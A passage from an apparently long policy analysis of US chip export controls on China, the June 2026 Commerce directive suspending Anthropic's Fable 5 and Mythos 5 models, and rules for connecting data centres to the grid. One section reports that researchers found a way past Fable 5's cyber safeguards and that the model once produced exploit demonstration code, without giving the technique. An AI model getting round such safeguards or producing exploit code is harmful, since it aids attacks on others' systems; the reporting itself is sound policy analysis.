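DeepSeek's own statements suggest that a shortage of advanced chips held it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The V3.2 technical report, from December 2025, attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its using less training compute than leading closed models. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's.

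Nobody outside DeepSeek knows for certain which chips trained V4. In February 2026, before the model's release, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The official expected DeepSeek to credit Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. In April, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that V4's technical report, unlike V3's, does not name the training chips and describes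 the model only as optimised to run on Ascends. V4 is evidence of weak enforcement if the official is right, but if Tom's Hardware is right, Huawei's chips have become good enough to train a leading Chinese model, which would be much worse news for supporters of the controls.

### Experiments and users

The 2,048 chips used to train V3 provide less than a tenth of a percent of the computing power that China had at the end of 2025. A country with far fewer chips than its rival can still gather enough for one training run. The shortage affects the work before and after the run more than the run itself.

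Before a large training run, developers test many ideas on smaller models, and most of the ideas fail. A team with plenty of chips can try dozens at once and scale up the best, while a team short of chips has to pick a few and is more likely to follow methods that others have shown to work. This may be why Chinese developers stay close behind the leaders but seldom take the lead themselves.

Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that his team's compute went mostly to delivering current projects, while OpenAI and others could use theirs to explore future designs (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). He said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With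 US*. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leaders through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years (Business Today, *‘Stretched thin’*, 2026). Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported.

The speakers had something to gain from these public remarks, since a company that complains of scarcity may get more help from its government or investors. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier. Tang's warning also fits poorly with the next six months, when his own company's GLM-5.2 helped narrow the gap.

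Once a model is trained, the shortage limits how many people a company can serve and at what price. DeepSeek said it might lower the price of V4 Pro once Huawei made more Ascend 950s. A company can partly get around the shortage by publishing a model's weights, which lets customers abroad run the model on their own chips, including Nvidia's. The company gains users without needing the hardware to serve them, but gives up most of the revenue.

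Single training runs are now getting large enough for the shortage to affect them too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot relied heavily on Nvidia chips outside China to train it, Parekh writes, citing The Information. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all its foreign computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

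Z.ai is already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could delay it into 2027. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs like a model three or four times as large.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

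The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because there is no otherwise identical country that can buy any chip it wants. Europe can buy Nvidia's best chips but has produced no model that rivals the leading Chinese ones, which suggests that talent, money and ambition also matter a great deal. Comparing China with itself before October 2022 doesn't help much either, because ChatGPT came out the following month and changed what developers everywhere were trying to build.

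The controls also take years to have their full effect. Chinese companies bought many chips before each rule took effect, and a chip can run for several years. Models from 2024 therefore reflect what China could buy in 2023 more than the rules in force when they came out. Rentals also make the controls' effect harder to judge, since a model trained in Johor counts as a Chinese success although it depended on chips whose supply Washington could cut off.

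If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the November rule or American developers' safeguards against distillation were responsible. Moonshot and Z.ai have in effect made predictions about the rule, but American developers complicated any test of them by policing distillation much more aggressively from September. According to Chinese researchers cited by Parekh, the newest American models mark their text with a statistical fingerprint and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October, before the rule, that their gap with American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost distillation entirely. One of Reuters's sources partly blamed the American safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5.

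### Military effects

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the 2022 controls, but the limited public evidence suggests that small military projects can avoid them. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents in January 2024 and found military bodies, universities and state institutes still buying restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in small numbers. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under US sanctions for its military ties, had bought six A100 chips. Later that year, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on a small open-weight model from Meta.

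The controls may have done more to slow large simulations and military systems that need the best general models, but China does not publish the information needed to check. Its armed forces can download the leading Chinese models and run them on a few dozen chips, so any lag or progress in civilian models probably affects the military too.

Cyberattack is the only militarily important skill with public measurements. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. K3 also failed to run code of its own choosing through any of 41 known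 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, while the best American models did so with 20 of them on average.

Such a lead is useful even if it lasts only months, because defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. It is much less useful for weapons that take a decade to develop. The tests also don't establish that chips caused the difference, since Moonshot may have put less effort into this skill.

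### The dispute over whether the controls work

Supporters say the controls preserve an American lead. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and argues for keeping China short of it, with limits that BIS updates faster than companies can find ways round them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. In his view, its V3 model was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, and a company that could do so well with few chips would do better with many.

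Opponents reply that the lead is small. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News, calls it "narrow and fragile". But a small lead does not disprove Amodei's claim that it would be even smaller, or gone, without the controls. The testimony of Liang and Lin supports his claim, as does Moonshot's dependence on foreign Nvidia chips. I have found no comparable evidence that Chinese developers would have built worse models with more chips.

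Phenomenal World argues the opposite, that the controls were "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it". Lin partly agrees, saying that scarcity forces Chinese teams to optimise in ways they otherwise would not. Officials have also underestimated Chinese industry. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI later put the figure at 800,000, although many of those chips contained dies from TSMC.

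China gains no lasting advantage from inventing efficient methods, because they spread quickly and American developers can apply DeepSeek's published techniques to many more chips. A domestic chip industry is a more lasting gain. Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment, however, hold the industry back. Production figures can show how fast it is growing, but not how fast it would have grown without the controls.

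Jensen Huang and other industry leaders also argue that lost sales in China leave less money for American research. Nvidia's accounts don't support this so far. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, and its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. As long as customers elsewhere buy every chip Nvidia can make, a lost Chinese order costs it little. The argument will become stronger if demand weakens, and it is already stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment such as Applied Materials, which earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024.

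The remaining objection is that the controls make the world more dangerous. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that cutting China off from chips made in Taiwan reduces what it would lose by attacking the island. China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, which weakens his argument, but data on past sales can't show how much access to chips would matter in a decision to go to war. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo wrote in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that treating AI as a race to win pushes the US and China towards an arms race and makes cooperation on safety harder.

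Chip controls evidently don't prevent the United States and China from reaching some agreements on AI. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to communicate better about AI risks in the same week that the remote-access rule took effect. But both agreements were brief statements of principle, and neither gave the two governments a way to inspect each other's AI systems, which would take much more trust.

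## Government control of access to models

Chip controls limit what people can train and run, but a government can also restrict who receives a finished model's weights, or who uses a hosted model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A thief who gets a model's weights can copy them without limit, and nobody can recall them, whereas a smuggled chip is a single device that wears out. Access to a hosted model is much easier to take back, because the developer can switch it off within hours. The United States wrote a control on weights in 2025 that it never enforced, and in June 2026 it imposed a control on access that lasted 18 days.

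### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on model weights, entry 4E091, to the Commerce Control List in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule also sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. Under entry 4E091, a developer would have needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if it had not published them and had used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. The count included later fine-tuning but not data preparation.

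Training on that scale takes about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days, if they reach 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because larger training runs generally produce better models, and it said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The proxy is rough, since by Epoch AI's speculative estimates xAI's Grok 4 was trained with five times the threshold amount of compute and OpenAI's GPT-5 with only two-thirds of it, although GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index.

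BIS planned to refuse most applications to export model weights, except to the eighteen allies and partners in the first tier. It argued that a single theft of the weights could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything a model can do. Someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. For the same reason, BIS extended the control to closed models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips.

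It deliberately did not restrict hosted models. Foreign customers could keep using even the most advanced ones over the internet, because BIS wanted to keep the weights in secure places while the rest of the world benefited from the models. The June 2026 directive did nearly the opposite. The table compares the two for an American developer whose model falls under both.

| Case | Entry 4E091, as written | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
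|---|---|---|
| The developer stores the weights on its own secured server in Malaysia | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| The developer sends the weights to a Malaysian company | Licence needed, usually refused | Licence needed |
| A Canadian employee works with the weights in California | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A customer in Paris asks the hosted model a question | No licence needed | Licence needed |

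Entry 4E091 might have changed little in practice, because BIS judged that developers already guarded their best weights closely. It would mainly have affected storage abroad, where developers would have had to meet set security standards. BIS declined to enforce the rule in May 2025 and deleted the entry in November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. The general prohibitions in the EAR probably still apply to unpublished weights, so an American developer would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List.

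### Developers' own bans

Because no rule covers hosted models, developers have mostly decided for themselves which foreign customers to serve. OpenAI began blocking connections to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other places Anthropic does not serve. This ownership rule resembles BIS's ultimate-parent test for chips.

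A private ban is weaker than a licence requirement. A customer who gets round it risks losing an account, not going to prison, and one developer's refusal sends business to another that is willing to sell, as Microsoft and OpenAI have been in some cases. Nor do the bans keep determined users out. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers query its models systematically in order to copy their abilities, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

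### The directive of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. It also required agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, with a deadline in August.

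A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

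At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS had often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, but normally to stop sales to particular customers. This one covered everyone in the world who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, including members of Anthropic's own staff in California.

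Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, because it could not check nationality in real time. A chip exporter has a delivery address and can ask who owns the buyer, but a login does not show a user's nationality or immigration status, and an IP address shows at most the user's location. Even when a business account belongs to an American company, the person using it may be a Canadian employee.

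Two weeks later, Lutnick made a partial exception. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter of June 26 let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. The distinction makes some sense, since officials knew who the Mythos users were but could not know who all the Fable users were.

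On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored general access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

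### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had turned to export law only when the company refused.

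Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

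Anthropic replied on the day of the letter, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling models for weaknesses of this size would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

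Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small and older ones and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI in Beijing. If those tests are right, the directive did not deprive China of the ability to produce this demonstration, because a Chinese model could already do it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests.

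The company ran these tests on its own product, and officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else a similar bypass might give access to. But Anthropic says that CAISI examined both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless officials knew of something that neither side has described.

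Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with comparable cyber skills. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI's experience is weak evidence against the lawfare explanation. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol that month to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House. The government treated Anthropic more strictly, though, by imposing a licence requirement with penalties.

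### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported skills gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

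Both provisions also apply only if something is exported, and with a hosted model it isn't obvious what the export is. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, including some of the researchers a developer would need to fix a faulty safeguard.

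A model's answers reach the user. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a translation or a recipe would not. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. To justify a ban on all use by foreigners, Commerce would have to argue that the ban was a necessary precaution against the dangerous answers. Whether it was necessary depends on how well the models' safeguards work, which was the point in dispute.

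The directive restricted access, and the government's case looks weakest on this point. Inside the United States, the EAR treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Fable 5's users don't see its weights, its source code or a description of how it works. BIS's opinions on cloud computing since 2009 also weigh against the government's case.

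Commerce could answer that access to a model is equivalent to its release, because users can distill it by training another model on its answers. In reply, the essay compares those answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For those users, the simpler reply is that the developer sends only the model's answers.

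Commerce had few better options. Entry 4E091 would not have helped, because it covered model weights but not hosted access. The essay suggests that Commerce could not have used it because the Trump administration had rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but the entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, though unenforced. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary entry that sets technical limits for all developers' models. Developers would then at least know in advance which models worry the government.

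No court has settled the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the directive. In its complaint, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The suit ended without a ruling after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. In November, BIS regulated Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres by controlling where the chips go, rather than by declaring remote use an export. That choice is at least consistent with doubts about the legal theory the government used in June.

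### Weights and the First Amendment

A control on weights also raises a constitutional question, because the First Amendment most clearly disfavours requiring a licence to publish. The nearest precedents concern the licences that the government required in the 1990s for putting encryption software on the internet. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges in California held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code deserves protection, but added that what the code does when it runs affects how far the government may regulate it.

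Model weights are harder to classify as speech under the First Amendment than source code. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, while nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers study, modify and discuss published weights, and a rule against publishing them would stop that exchange along with the dangerous uses. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

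The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must carry the burden of proof there. In export licensing, by contrast, the applicant has to persuade the government, and the Export Control Reform Act bars most ordinary court review, though not constitutional claims.

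Legion also argued that the hosted model Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind American sanctions, forbids the president to restrict trade in such materials. The Export Control Reform Act has no such limit, so the argument would matter more if the government used sanctions law instead.

### Published weights

The EAR do not cover published technology or software, which means anything its owner has made available to the public without limits on sharing it. So once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may send them anywhere. Even without that exemption, BIS could do little about copies on thousands of computers around the world.

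BIS also had policy reasons for leaving open-weight models out of entry 4E091. It knew of none that had been trained with as many as 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. The entry also excluded models that people made by retraining a published model to a limited extent, even if they kept the result private.

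The entry also exempted any closed model no more capable than the best published one, on the grounds that no one would have reason to steal it. The control would have weakened as published models improved. If the best published model trailed the leading American models by about half a year, as the leading Chinese models generally have, the entry would have stopped covering a new American model after about that long. A Chinese company that had trained a covered model on Nvidia chips could have removed it from control immediately by publishing it.

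Customers can also switch to open models when a government cuts off a closed one. KrASIA reported that American companies' use of Chinese models rose sharply after the June restrictions.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints, of which hardware is the clearest. A model with 750 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, needs the memory of ten H100s just to load, and serving many users takes far more. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely someone can use a published model, but it doesn't prevent an army or a laboratory from using it.

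The EAR also limit the help Americans may give foreign military-intelligence users, which could cover adapting a freely available model for them. BIS could also try to act before an American developer publishes a model's weights, by telling the developer that it needs a licence. Intervening then would be most effective, but it would also face the strongest First Amendment objection. A licence requirement of this kind would not affect weights published in China.

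### Rules and bills in December 2026

The United States still has no law under which an agency routinely approves or blocks AI models. It has the voluntary arrangement in the June executive order, and the government could also issue another letter. Kessler linked the two at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that developers now knew BIS could restrict a model's spread if they stayed outside the arrangement.

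An arrangement backed by that threat is only partly voluntary, and outsiders can see little of how it works. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a list of approved organisations that was not public and that nobody could apply to join. The company cooperated but said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Members of Congress had similar complaints. A June 18 letter from Representative Liccardo's office called the directive a significant new use of export law with consequences for the whole industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters instead of through rules that apply equally to everyone.

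Secrecy and speed can still be useful. A public rule takes months to write, and if a model enabled serious attacks, the government would want to act the same day. The problem in June was that Commerce applied a measure designed to stop a shipment to a known buyer to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Allies lost access to a tool for defending their networks, and some European lawmakers saw the American "kill switch" as a reason to build their own AI.

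The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would strengthen the government's legal position but would not by itself put any model under control. BIS would still have to decide that a hosted model is subject to the EAR and that its use endangers the country.

Other proposals would give the government explicit power to block models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay shortly before the June letter. He wanted it to be based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk,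 and would not require outside evaluators to be licensed. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

The draft's standard of proof resembles the one in *Freedman*, since the government would have to make its case in court. This standard would protect developers against a repeat of June, because nothing publicly known about Fable 5 comes close to an imminent catastrophe. It could also prevent the government from acting when the danger is real but hard to prove in advance, which is likely to be the usual situation with a new model.

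## How electricity is allocated to data centres

An American company can buy as many advanced chips as Nvidia will sell it, but it may wait years for a grid connection to power them. Utilities, regional grid operators, state regulators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) each control part of the connection process.

### From a request to a power supply

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a certain site by a certain date. Engineers then do a grid study, simulating the network with the data centre added. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, either in normal operation or after a major line or power plant failed. If any would, the study lists the upgrades needed, such as a new substation.

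Small grid upgrades may take months, but high-voltage lines take much longer. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) reports that an interstate line takes ten years to build on average. The median transmission project spends 34 months in the most detailed kind of federal environmental review, compared with 15 months for a pipeline.

Applicants wait in a queue because engineers can't study every request at once. The studies also depend on one another, so if a 500-megawatt project drops out, engineers have to redo the studies for the projects behind it, which may need fewer upgrades. Many requests are speculative, since a developer that wants one data centre can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets a connection first. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators made new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 percent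 of the electricity they had requested, even if they used less. Requests to the utility fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

At the end of this process, the data centre gets firm or interruptible service. With firm service, the utility plans to supply the customer at every hour of the year. With interruptible service, also called non-firm, the utility can cut the customer off when line or power plant capacity runs short.

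| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Contract and retail price | The utility, on terms that the state regulator approves |
| Grid study and queue | The utility, often with the regional grid operator |
| Who pays for upgrades | The state regulator for local wires, FERC for interstate transmission |
| New power plants | Private investors or utilities, with state permits |
| The building itself | Mostly local government |

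Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the electricity markets for many utilities. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the large concentration of data centres in northern Virginia. Utilities in most of the Southeast and much of the West do this work themselves. Texas has its own grid, which is almost entirely outside FERC's authority.

### The December 2025 order to PJM

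Some developers tried to avoid the wait through co-location, which means building next to an existing power plant and taking electricity directly from it. Amazon planned such a data centre beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but in November 2024 FERC refused to approve an increase in its supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. Other utilities had objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying its share of the costs, and that the plant's power would no longer be available to everyone else.

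On December 18, 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for data centres that draw power from a neighbouring plant were inadequate and ordered it to offer three new services: temporary interruptible service while upgrades are under way, firm service up to an agreed number of megawatts, and interruptible service up to an agreed number. For example, a 500-megawatt data centre that takes 450 megawatts from the plant next door could contract and pay for 50 megawatts of firm service from the grid, but it would have to cut its demand whenever the plant shut down.

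### The June 2026 orders to six grid operators

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider a national rule for customers above 20 megawatts, arguing that connections to the interstate grid fall under federal authority. FERC instead issued separate orders on June 18, 2026 to the six grid operators it regulates, whose regions account for nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Wilson and Li (2026) suggest in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that separate orders will be harder for states to challenge in court than a national rule.

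The orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. Co-located customers come under separate provisions. Fifty megawatts can power roughly 36,000 H100s or 25,000 B200s, including their cooling and other equipment. BIS's remote-access rule begins to apply at 760 H100s, which would need only about one megawatt, so electricity regulators would have no special reason to notice them.

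FERC gave each operator 30 days to report on whether it would have enough generation, and 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. According to Wilson and Li, it also made clear what it wanted in them:

- Engineers should complete studies in 60 to 90 days, and applicants should make larger financial commitments as their projects advance.
- The customer should contribute a minimum amount to the upgrades built for it, even if it never opens the data centre or uses less power than planned.
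- A data centre should be able to take power as available while it waits for upgrades.
- Operators should consider studying a data centre together with a new power plant nearby, because the two put less strain on the grid if the plant generates no more than the data centre uses.

The operators started from different positions. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, already had most of these rules. The Midwest's operator had seen data-centre capacity grow by 43 percent a year since 2020 but admitted it had no consistent way to assess such large customers. New England had received few proposals, and California's operator leaves connections to the utilities.

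*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes FERC's orders to grid operators as falling short of what the Trump administration wanted. But FERC Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

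The operators' proposals reached FERC by mid-November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for large loads alone. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs. Later that month, Allsup (2026) found in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that the rules were more fragmented than ever.

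### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

A faster connection does not help much if there are too few power plants. PJM uses capacity auctions to pay plant owners in advance for promising that their plants will be available. The December 2025 auction left it about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target, and the next auction also fell short. PJM's board expects about 70 gigawatts of new large loads by 2038.

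On August 13, 2026, PJM asked FERC to let it cut power to some new data centres before any other customers in a shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers*, the plan covered new loads of 50 megawatts or more at a single site that had not brought their own generation or otherwise secured supply by June 1, 2027. Existing data centres were exempt. PJM would cut off the new ones before calling on businesses that it pays to reduce their demand, and households would come much later in the order.

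PJM would have compensated the data centres at half the penalty rate that applies to those businesses in a full emergency. It also proposed a registry of all sites of 50 megawatts or more, listing each site's location, demand and source of supply.

The plan had a good economic argument. Grids have enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days of the year, so many plants are idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up an average of 0.25 percent of their maximum annual consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours a year at full power. A developer that loses 22 hours of computing a year is far better off than one that waits an extra year to open. A training run can save its progress and resume later, but a company serving chatbot users would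 have to send their requests to another data centre or use backup generators.

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It said PJM's method of cutting off large loads that lack matching new generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). *Strike Two* (2026), from the gas industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News, reports that FERC kept two small parts.

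The decision differs from the June orders, in which FERC claimed authority over how large loads get transmission service, because it concerned retail service, which states regulate. Data centres usually buy their electricity from a utility as retail customers, and PJM's plan would in effect have set the terms on which some of them could lose power. In electricity law, discrimination means treating similar customers differently without a good reason. Under PJM's plan, two identical data centres could have faced very different risks of being cut off because one opened in May 2027 and the other in July.

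A 2025 Texas law already requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. Texas could act more easily than PJM because its legislature has authority over both the grid operator and retail service, while PJM has to work with 13 states, the District of Columbia and FERC.

### Buying emergency supply

PJM also responded to the shortage by planning a backstop procurement, a purchase of power supply outside its usual auctions. It was going to accept offers from September 30 to October 21, but postponed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan. FERC's main concern was who would pay, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026).

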